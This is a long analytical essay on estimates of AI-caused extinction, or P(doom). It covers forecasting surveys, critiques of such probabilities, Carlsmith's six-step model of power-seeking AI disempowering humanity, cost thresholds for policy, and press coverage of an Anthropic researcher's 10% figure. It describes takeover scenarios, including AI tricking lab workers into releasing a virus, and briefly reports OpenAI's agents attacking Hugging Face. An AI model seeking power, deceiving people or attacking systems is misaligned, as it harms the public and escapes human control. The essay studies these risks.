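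The lower answers look unreliable. One in 20 million is hundreds of times below the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, such as asteroids, which was about one in 23,000. The lightning example may have pulled people's answers down as much as percentages push them up. The experiment also changed the examples and the answer format together, so it is unclear which had the effect. Still, it is strong evidence that members of the public have no stable number in mind when they answer. It is also a reason to be suspicious when a researcher gives 1 or 2% without much thought, but less of a reason to doubt a figure that a researcher has worked out step by step and defended.

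### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters every few months. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, which asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe under different assumptions about progress by 2030. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI becomes able to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and at 2% if it remains a capable assistant.

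Both figures are probabilities of catastrophe, not extinction. As in 2022, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. A disaster that killed 900 million people would count, even though more than seven billion would survive. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If that ratio still held, the 10% forecast would correspond to roughly a 2.5% chance of extinction, assuming rapid progress.

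The panel's 10% is for a different outcome from Hubinger's similar figure, which was for the death of everyone within ten years. For 2030, the panel's median expert gave a catastrophe only a 1% chance, even assuming rapid progress.

Superforecasters on the same panel gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters are evidently not reluctant in general to believe that AI will do harm, so their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk more likely reflect a specific doubt that such harm would ever reach everyone.

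### Economists, superforecasters and AI-company employees

None of these tournaments separated AI company employees from other experts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did so in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They put the same questions about the American economy to academic economists, employees of the companies that build the leading models, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public.

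The groups gave similar answers. The median respondent in each group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, somewhat faster than official forecasts. Differences between groups were small compared with differences within them, so a forecaster's employer is a weak guide to their forecast. As an invented example, suppose AI-company employees forecast growth of 3% on average and economists 2.5%, and individual forecasts in both groups have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen employee would forecast higher growth than a randomly chosen economist only about 59% of the time.

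This is good evidence against the idea that an AI company's staff all repeat the company's line, at least on economic growth. Employees who own shares have a reason to talk up AI's effect on the economy, yet their median forecast was no higher than any other group's. But every group can consult the long record of economic growth, which pulls their forecasts together, and there is no such record for extinction. Some people also join or avoid an AI company because of their views on catastrophe, but few do so because of their views on GDP. Affiliation could therefore be a much better guide to an employee's extinction figure than to their growth forecast.

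Karger and his colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. The sceptics and the concerned experts in 2023 had divided in much the same way. An AI company's employees know most about how fast the technology is improving, but differing views on that explained less of the disagreement in both studies.

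## The argument that these probabilities should not guide policy: Narayanan and Kapoor

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take this spread as a sign that nobody has a sound basis for any of the figures. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard such estimates. Their main objection doesn't depend on who employs the forecaster, so it would apply even to a researcher with inside knowledge and no conflict of interest.

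### Frequencies, models and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by past frequencies, by a model, or by judgement alone.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Someone has to decide which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

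A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable model exists for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

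That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite reasons that participants in the tournament wrote down. One was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such speculation, but they see no special knowledge in it. A good forecasting record cannot replace an explanation either. They calculate that it could take about a hundred million scored forecasts to expose a forecaster who knew every probability exactly but never gave one below 1%.

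Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the figures are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They leave aside possible biases in the other direction, on the grounds that people are using high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restrictions. That is a fair way to assign the burden of proof in a political dispute, but someone who wants the best estimate has to consider both kinds of bias.

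### Why a government needs more than a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it would disadvantage people who benefit from those models, and it would owe them a better explanation than a forecaster's intuition.

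Narayanan and Kapoor's standard here concerns coercion. They don't object to forecasting as research, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A reader who raises their estimate from 2% to 4% after hearing Hubinger isn't coercing anyone, so the standard doesn't apply to that reader.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials interpret the figures consistently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. If officials take the figures literally and treat extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice, whether the estimate is 10% or 0.0001%.

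Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on the essay, which appeared in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if the risk is high.

His question exposes a weakness in the appeal to reasonable disagreement. People who might die if AI escaped control could reasonably reject the belief that the danger is negligible, and nobody asked for their consent either. Governments don't always treat inaction as the neutral choice. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and regulators don't need an estimate of how many people it would otherwise kill. That precedent supports requiring AI companies to produce evidence of safety, and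 a government could require this without endorsing anyone's P(doom).

### From unreliable numbers to resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the risk, and that it is unclear even whether a policy would raise or lower it. Licensing requirements and bans on downloadable models might keep careless people from getting dangerous systems, but they might also leave the world dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw or theft could do harm everywhere.

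Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risks, and they expect these measures to help no matter what AI turns out to be. They also favour open releases and more competition, but they admit that these two policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

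Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that a restriction needs an unusually strong justification if it responds to predicted harm instead of harm that has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features a restriction has, the more evidence its supporters should produce.

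OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months after that essay appeared. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, a rule about how companies contain their own agents now needs less justification, because it would respond to harm that has happened and would burden those responsible for it. A ban meant to prevent extinction needs as much justification as before, because extinction remains a predicted harm. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that speculative risks can be treated as a separate category. The attack lends that objection some support, since a speculative risk can become an actual harm within a few months.

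### Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability

After Hubinger's post in September 2026, Heidy Khlaaf raised a related objection. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she said in a CNN report carried by Scripps News. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it was wrong.

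Anyone alive in 2037 will know that "AI will kill everyone by 2036" was false. Their survival won't disprove "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036", because a person who believes that expects to survive. A dry day doesn't disprove a 30% chance of rain either, but rain forecasts can be checked in bulk by counting how often it rains on days given a 30% chance. Nobody can check extinction forecasts this way.

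Khlaaf's demand is more damaging to the reasoning behind some of the figures. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN that he was worried about an AI that could start from almost nothing and build its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, rather than one that seized existing weapons. Khlaaf can point out that nuclear facilities aren't connected to the public internet, but that is little evidence against a forecast about methods nobody has thought of. Soares's argument is not absurd, since a chess novice can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. But the novice's confidence comes from a long record of such games, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

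Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that appeals to an unfathomable AI were fine in casual conversation, but that lawmakers needed a chain of measurable evidence. A forecaster can partly meet this need by saying in advance which discoveries would lower the estimate and by how much, though Hubinger did not do so in the post.

### Grace's and Alexander's replies

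Katja Grace runs the large surveys of AI researchers. In her AI Impacts FAQ, she gives two reasons for asking for their guesses, one of which is that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The surveys show that this is false, even if every percentage in them is inaccurate. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that, but they object to going from "many researchers are worried" to a policy that makes sense if the probability of extinction is 10% but not if it is 0.1%.

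Grace's other reason is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. Any decision about a new technology, including leaving it alone, is a bet on what the technology will do, so a government that refuses to use researchers' guesses will act on someone else's. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a bet when they recommend open releases despite the danger those releases would pose if superintelligence arrived. They must think that danger unlikely or distant enough to accept. Grace calls the forecasts rough, and thinks they are often a better reason to investigate the danger urgently than to act on the exact figures. Her argument doesn't show that a survey's median is the right number to bet on, and she doesn't claim that it is.

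Some people deny that decisions need probabilities at all. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani recommends proposing several courses of action, criticising each of them and choosing the one that survives best. This is good advice, but it still involves guessing how likely the danger is, because a critic who says that a ban is too expensive for so remote a danger has already judged the danger unlikely.

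Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), published before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, answers people who think it makes no sense to give a probability to something that can happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about this. They object that these particular forecasts have too little basis.

Alexander's argument poses a stronger challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that experts should drop the numbers and say plainly that they are worried. He imagines engineers who report that a landing on Mars by 2050 is "very unlikely". The same phrase would also describe a trip to Pluto or another galaxy by then. A space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but it couldn't tell from such words which the engineers meant. Coxon's statement that AI "could" kill everyone is vague in the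 same way.

But Alexander also says that a probability doesn't show how much the person giving it knows, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. He would give a 50% chance of heads both for a fair coin and for a coin that is probably biased in a direction he doesn't know. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin. For the other coin, it is now 11/12, or about 92%, if every degree of bias was equally likely at the start. Most estimates of extinction resemble the one for the second coin, because a modest amount of new evidence ought to change them a lot. Alexander replies that people who care how much evidence lies behind a number can ask. A government about to do something irreversible should ask, and should give less weight to a number if the person who gave it can't answer.

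Alexander also compares quoting Bengio's 20% to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases, the speaker points to experts who have arguments. The comparison is too generous, because climatologists broadly agree, while Bengio's figure is at least 2,000 times LeCun's.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended numerical probabilities on different grounds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that they show who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as AI's effects on the economy, which people can check within a few years, but the argument gives little support to probabilities of extinction.

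### Carlsmith's six steps

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain how they reached their figures. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made one of the most thorough attempts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity, an outcome broader than extinction.

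He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
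| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He put the third step at only 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone used the systems. He put the fifth step at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is still very far from the end of human control, and governments might respond in time.

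A reader who is more pessimistic about both of those steps can replace each 40% with 70%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.157

The total triples to about 16%. If the reader puts the third step at 20% and the fifth at 10%, the total falls to about 0.6%. The reader can make either change without judging Carlsmith's honesty or employer. He warns that the people he discusses AI with are mostly friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and that this may have influenced him. A reader who suspects such an influence can identify the step they think it distorted most, and can ask an alignment researcher about the third step and someone who protects power grids about the fifth. Given only a figure such as "more than 10%", they would have to guess how much to discount it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also divides the subject into claims closely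 related to Carlsmith's premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note he added to the report gives only the new total. If he had become certain of the first two steps and left his other original numbers alone, the product would have been 9.9%, so faster progress in AI wouldn't have been enough by itself. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one later step, or have given more weight to catastrophes that don't follow the six steps.

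Breaking an estimate into steps doesn't give it the grounding that Narayanan and Kapoor want, because all six inputs are still judgements. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for them, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The number of steps can also distort the answer. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, and ten steps at 90% each bring the product down to 35%. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-step version, which also gave about 5%, though by then he was used to his first answer.

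A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add a second one:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all human work arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the important decisions, p₃ that its aims are bad for people from the start, and p₄ that initially good aims go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If each is 50%, the risk from aims that are bad from the start is 12.5%, and aims that go wrong later add 6.25%. The two economists show that inputs like these can reproduce the well-known figures of Hinton, Musk and others, but warn that they invented the inputs, so a total that matches someone's P(doom) is no evidence that the person reasoned that way.

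### When the number changes the decision

Suppose a policy costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a disaster that would cost L. If p is the probability of the disaster without the policy, the expected benefit is p × r × L, and the policy is worth its cost when p is higher than

C / (r × L)

This is the threshold at which the decision changes. The following example uses invented policies and sets the loss from the disaster at $1,000 trillion, a little under ten years of world economic output. That is a low figure for everyone's death, but if the figure were infinite, even a tiny probability of disaster would justify any expense to prevent it.

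| | Incident reporting and outside testing | Five-year worldwide halt to training the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $20 trillion |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 25% |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 1% | $100 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 20% | $2 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Threshold | 0.1% | 8% |

Reporting and testing are worth the money at both 1% and 20%. A legislator deciding on them needn't work out whether Hubinger's job has biased his figure, because even a tenth of it would be well above the threshold for those measures. The halt is worthwhile at 20% but not at 1%, so discounting for affiliation could change that decision. The quality of the evidence also matters much more for the halt. The median in Grace's survey doubled from 5% to 10%, which would take it across the halt's 8% threshold even if few researchers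 had really changed their minds.

The threshold depends just as much on what the policy would achieve. If the halt removed only 10% of the risk, it would be justified only if the probability of extinction were above 20%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such restrictions make disaster more likely, no probability could justify the halt, and a higher one would strengthen the case against it. Two people who agree on P(doom) can therefore disagree about whether to support a halt.

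Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion about cheaper measures using a full economic model, in which even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety research. Some of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend don't depend on any minimum probability. Better protection for hospital computers would be worth paying for even if AI could never cause extinction, because criminals already attack hospitals. *Radical Optionality*, which recommends keeping a government's options open across many possible futures, does depend on a minimum probability, though perhaps a low one, because it assumes a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years.

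Someone who can't settle on one probability can use a range, such as 1 to 20%, and see whether the decision is the same throughout. It is the same for reporting and testing but not for the halt, so a government needs a rule for deciding whether to impose the halt. A very cautious government would impose it if any reasonable estimate was above 8%. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle comes closer to requiring that even the lowest reasonable estimate be above 8%, since otherwise some reasonable people could reject the case for the halt.

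A range also gives information that an average leaves out. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates treats the probability of each step as uncertain and gets a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the possible values differ by factors of ten or a hundred. For example, a government might think the risk is either 30% or 0.1%, depending on how hard alignment is, and consider the two equally likely. Its average is about 15%, which is enough to justify the halt in the example. But there is an even chance that the halt would waste nearly all of its $20 trillion cost. Finding out first which figure was right would be worth up to about $10 trillion, if the answer came early enough to act on.

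## How the press reported the 10% figure in September 2026

To compare Hubinger's estimate with a threshold for action, a legislator would have needed to know the outcome and period it covered. Hubinger gave both in one sentence on X, but most people saw his figure in a headline or a news story. Reporters usually quoted the sentence correctly, but most of the mistakes were in the headlines, summaries and opening lines around it.

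### One sentence in seven outlets

Five articles show the range of coverage. They appeared in the Los Angeles Times, Scripps News, Axios (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026), CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*) and PinkNews (*More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, 2026). All five named Hubinger, identified his employer and reported that his figure was above 10%, but they differed on almost everything else.

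| | Period | Whose estimate | Financial interests | Reasons for concern | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | "This decade" in the summary, "within the next decade" in the article | Several researchers' in the summary, Hubinger's in the article | Big companies may want rules that hinder rivals | Loss of control, hacking, bioweapons | Unnamed "optimists" |
| Axios | Next decade | Hubinger's, "in his view" | Anthropic's coming share sale | No plan for controlling superintelligence | None named |
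| Scripps News | "Within the decade", then "within 10 years" | The industry's, then Hubinger's | None | Engineered disease, robots, nuclear weapons | Three, with affiliations |
| CBS News | Next decade | Hubinger's, quoting "I personally think" | None | No plan for aligning superintelligence | None |
| PinkNews | Next decade | Hubinger's, quoting "I personally think" | Coming share sales, raised by a critic | No alignment plan, AI that improves itself | Wendy Hall, UN adviser |

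Constantin's article for The Next Web and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also named Hubinger and included his ten-year timeframe.

Of the five outlets in the table, only PinkNews reported that Hubinger called the risk from current models low. Readers of the other four could therefore have thought he was warning them about the products they already use.

None of the five said whether Hubinger owns shares in Anthropic. He probably does, because he had worked there for at least ten months and employees start to own their promised shares after six. Reporters paid more attention to Coxon's money. Constantin mentioned Coxon's unvested equity. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for Fortune, Forlini (2026) wrote that Coxon gave up his shares and that this shielded him from the charge of profiting from Anthropic's listing,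 although he gave up only the chance to own them.

The reasons in these articles mostly came from people other than Hubinger. Scripps News quoted Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who said he could easily imagine a smarter AI tricking a laboratory worker into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares worried about robots building factories that build more robots. These scenarios illustrate how AI might cause extinction, but they don't explain why Hubinger chose 10% instead of 1%. A reporter could have told readers that Hubinger hadn't explained this either.

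Forlini did complain that Coxon hadn't provided enough evidence. She wanted screenshots, emails and examples of executives ignoring warning signs. She also quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon wasn't revealing any non-public information about the companies' practices. Such evidence could have supported Coxon's charge that the companies behave irresponsibly, but it would have done little to establish a probability of extinction, because a company's level of care doesn't determine whether the technology it is building is deadly.

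### From "the next decade" to "this decade"

Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", which is 2030, and Hubinger wrote of "the next decade", which ends in 2036.

The Los Angeles Times article correctly reported that Hubinger put the chance at greater than 10% "within the next decade". The three-point summary above the article attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" rather than to Hubinger alone. It also said AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", a deadline about six years earlier than his.

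Other outlets made similar slips. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used "within the decade" under its headline and "within the next decade" in its opening paragraph. Scripps News also used "within the decade", which can mean either the next ten years or the years before 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". It then quoted all three, but only Coxon had given that timeframe. Hubinger had said the next decade, and Samuel Marks "the next few years".

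Chen's headline attributed both the 10% figure and the year 2030 to Coxon. The article correctly credited Hubinger and gave the right period by its second paragraph, but anyone who saw only the headline, in a search result or a friend's post, would have got the wrong speaker and date.

The wrong date makes the danger look much more intense. If the risk is the same every year, at a rate r, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. A total risk of 10% then implies

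r = 1 − 0.9^(1/n)

Over ten years: 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.0% a year

Over four years: 1 − 0.9^(1/4) ≈ 2.6% a year

Moving the deadline from 2036 to 2030 therefore multiplies the yearly risk by about two and a half. A reader who believed Chen's headline and assumed the yearly risk stayed the same after 2030 would put the risk over Hubinger's full ten years at about 23%.

A constant rate is a simplification, and Hubinger's view suggests a rising one. If the risk were zero for the first four years and constant for the next six, it would be about 1.7% a year over those six. The chance of extinction by 2030 would then be zero, and the headline would be even further from what he believes.

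### Smaller changes to the claim

Hubinger wrote "more than 10%". *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), published by the San Francisco site SFist, turned that lower bound into Hubinger's estimate. The article's search-engine description also said the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in Hubinger's post. With that condition, the overall risk could be much lower than 10%. For example, it would be 5% if the risk were 10% without safeguards and zero with them, and there were a 50% chance of having safeguards.

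PinkNews put quotation marks in its headline around a sentence Hubinger didn't write, but this did little harm because the paraphrase was accurate. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* did more harm, because its full headline described companies as "knowing" that AI could kill all humans, when Hubinger had reported a belief. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented one employee's forecast as a threat by his employer.

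Some writers left the number out. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within ten years. That is true, but the phrase fits nearly everyone in the dispute, possibly including LeCun, whose figure is less than 0.01%.

Outlets also presented Hubinger's figure alongside estimates of different outcomes. Axios wrote that influential people had echoed his position for years, and its examples included Amodei's 25%, which Amodei had given for a range of bad outcomes broader than extinction. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* cited the same 25% to answer the question of who really believes in extinction. The article later explained that people could lose control of AI and survive, perhaps as something like pets.

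Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* shows a better way to present such a list. The chart includes a warning that definitions, periods and conditions vary, and it marks people who build or fund the systems they are judging. According to a note, the mark is an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. But the note limits the mark to people who lead or co-founded a frontier company, so an employee with shares would not be marked.

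### What climate coverage teaches about balance

Journalists often quote both sides to avoid bias. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, examined how this habit affected climate change coverage, using a random sample of 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. Climate scientists had largely agreed on that contribution for much of this period, so giving both views equal attention made a small minority look like half the field.

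Giving dissenters equal space makes sense in coverage of extinction by AI. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, a later round than the one with the 5% median, about half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower. A reporter who paired Hubinger with someone who thinks 10% is too high would have represented that split quite well. CBS News quoted no critic and added a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, which could leave a reader thinking that the experts agree.

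Pairing opposing views can still mislead when experts are divided. Scripps News quoted Soares, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, alongside critics who find the whole scenario poorly supported. Nobody in the article spoke for the many researchers who put the probability at 5 or 10%. They expect humanity to survive but also think the danger is serious, and a debate between two opposed camps tends to hide that combination.

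A survey result would help, though perhaps less than reporters might hope. For *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many economists stood on each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. They were worse than the others at distinguishing questions on which nearly all economists agreed from questions that divided them, even though they had seen the numbers.

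### Whom reporters chose to disagree

Constantin balanced the researchers' views with those of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who dismissed Coxon's warning. A second article, The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026), reported that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of September. Readers needed to know that because a customer who is leaving a supplier has a reason to belittle what the supplier's staff say.

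Michael is not Hubinger's peer on alignment. He might know more than Hubinger about how well the armed forces could protect their systems from a hostile AI, and it would have been useful for a reporter to ask him about that. He was also answering a different claim, since he rejected what The Next Web paraphrased as a warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Someone could reject that and still accept a 10% chance by 2036.

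LeCun is at least Hubinger's equal in machine learning. In its explainer, Axios quoted his view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and called him the founder of AMI Labs. Readers who don't know the name can tell that he has a company, but not that it develops AI or that he has a Turing Award, and they need both facts to decide how much to trust him.

Scripps News paid more attention to its critics' expertise. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared making a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. He added that plans for chemical weapons are already on the internet, and that controls on materials are the main safeguard against attacks. Herbert Lin of Stanford, who sits on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' science and security board, said that very few AI people know anything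 about nuclear weapons. Both men were discussing whether an AI could kill on that scale, a question on which Hubinger has no special authority. But neither gave a probability. Xing's doubts are as consistent with an estimate of 3% as with one of 0.001%, so readers can't tell how much he and Hubinger disagree.

PinkNews quoted Hall, who suggested a marketing motive but didn't dispute the probability. A reporter who presents a remark about motives as the opposing view leaves the estimate unchallenged.

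Two outlets disclosed the interests of the sceptics they quoted. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who called the arguments "sci-fi" and thought they helped AI companies recruit. The article noted that he works at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so readers could see that he was criticising a kind of argument used by people at a company he advises. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quoted a sceptical editorial in The Washington Post and mentioned that the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, had co-founded an AI laboratory in 2025. The editorial mainly argued that AI developers have no special knowledge of machines that don't exist yet. Readers can assess that argument on its merits, but may want to know about Bezos's laboratory before relying on the newspaper's warning against too much regulation.

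Unnamed critics are the least helpful to readers. The Los Angeles Times cited "optimists", and Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* cited "critics" who say extinction scenarios depend on enormous assumptions. Anonymity matters less when the article gives an argument, such as the optimists' point that AI would need humans to build things for it. But when an article reports only that some people are confident, the reader can't tell whether they study AI, sell it or invest in it.

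In its report on the three insiders, Axios said its journalists had spoken for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly frightened. This supports Coxon's claim about private fear, since the reporters didn't depend on him. Axios also admitted that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". Journalists can find out whether insiders are afraid by talking to enough of them, but those conversations can't establish whether the fear is justified.

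### How readers use disclosures

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to a disclosed interest comes from doctors. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or no one as its funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had (odds ratio 0.52). If 50% of doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, that ratio implies about 34% would be after a company-funded one.

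The doctors discounted rigorous company trials about as heavily as weak ones. They treated the disclosure as a general reason for distrust, even though a good design should protect against some of the bias they feared.

Expert readers with more information may react less to disclosures. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), by Leslie John and colleagues, describes a trial at a medical journal covering 1,480 manuscripts and 3,041 reviews. On a five-point scale, reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures gave an average quality rating of 2.74, and those who did not gave 2.70, a difference small enough to be chance. The reviewers had whole papers to judge, while the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment had only summaries, and someone who reads a one-line probability in a newspaper has even less information.

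Given these results, if an article says only that Hubinger probably owns Anthropic shares, many readers will discount his figure, although it is unclear whether a frightening forecast raises or lowers the value of those shares. A reporter who mentions the shares should therefore also say that the forecast could do either.

Disclosure can also change what an adviser says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly, with suggestions from advisers who could examine the jars closely. Advisers whose pay rewarded accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if their interest was secret and $24 if the estimators knew about it. The estimators discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra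 exaggeration, so their estimates rose by about a dollar. A speaker who discloses an interest before giving a number might likewise feel freer to exaggerate, but a newspaper that describes Hubinger's interests after he has posted can't have this effect on his figure.

### Numbers, words and comparisons

*Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (2004), by Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry, bears on whether readers would have been better off with words than with a doubtful percentage. The researchers told 120 patients taking cholesterol-lowering drugs about a side effect, using either a word or a number, and asked them how likely it was.

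| Side effect | What patients read | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "Common" | 34.2% |
| Constipation | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | "Rare" | 18% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | 2.1% |

Patients overestimated the risk in every case, but those who had read a word rather than a number overestimated it much more. "Could kill us all" and "non-zero chance" are vaguer than "rare", so readers have to supply their own number. A study of side effects can't show whether that number would be above or below Hubinger's.

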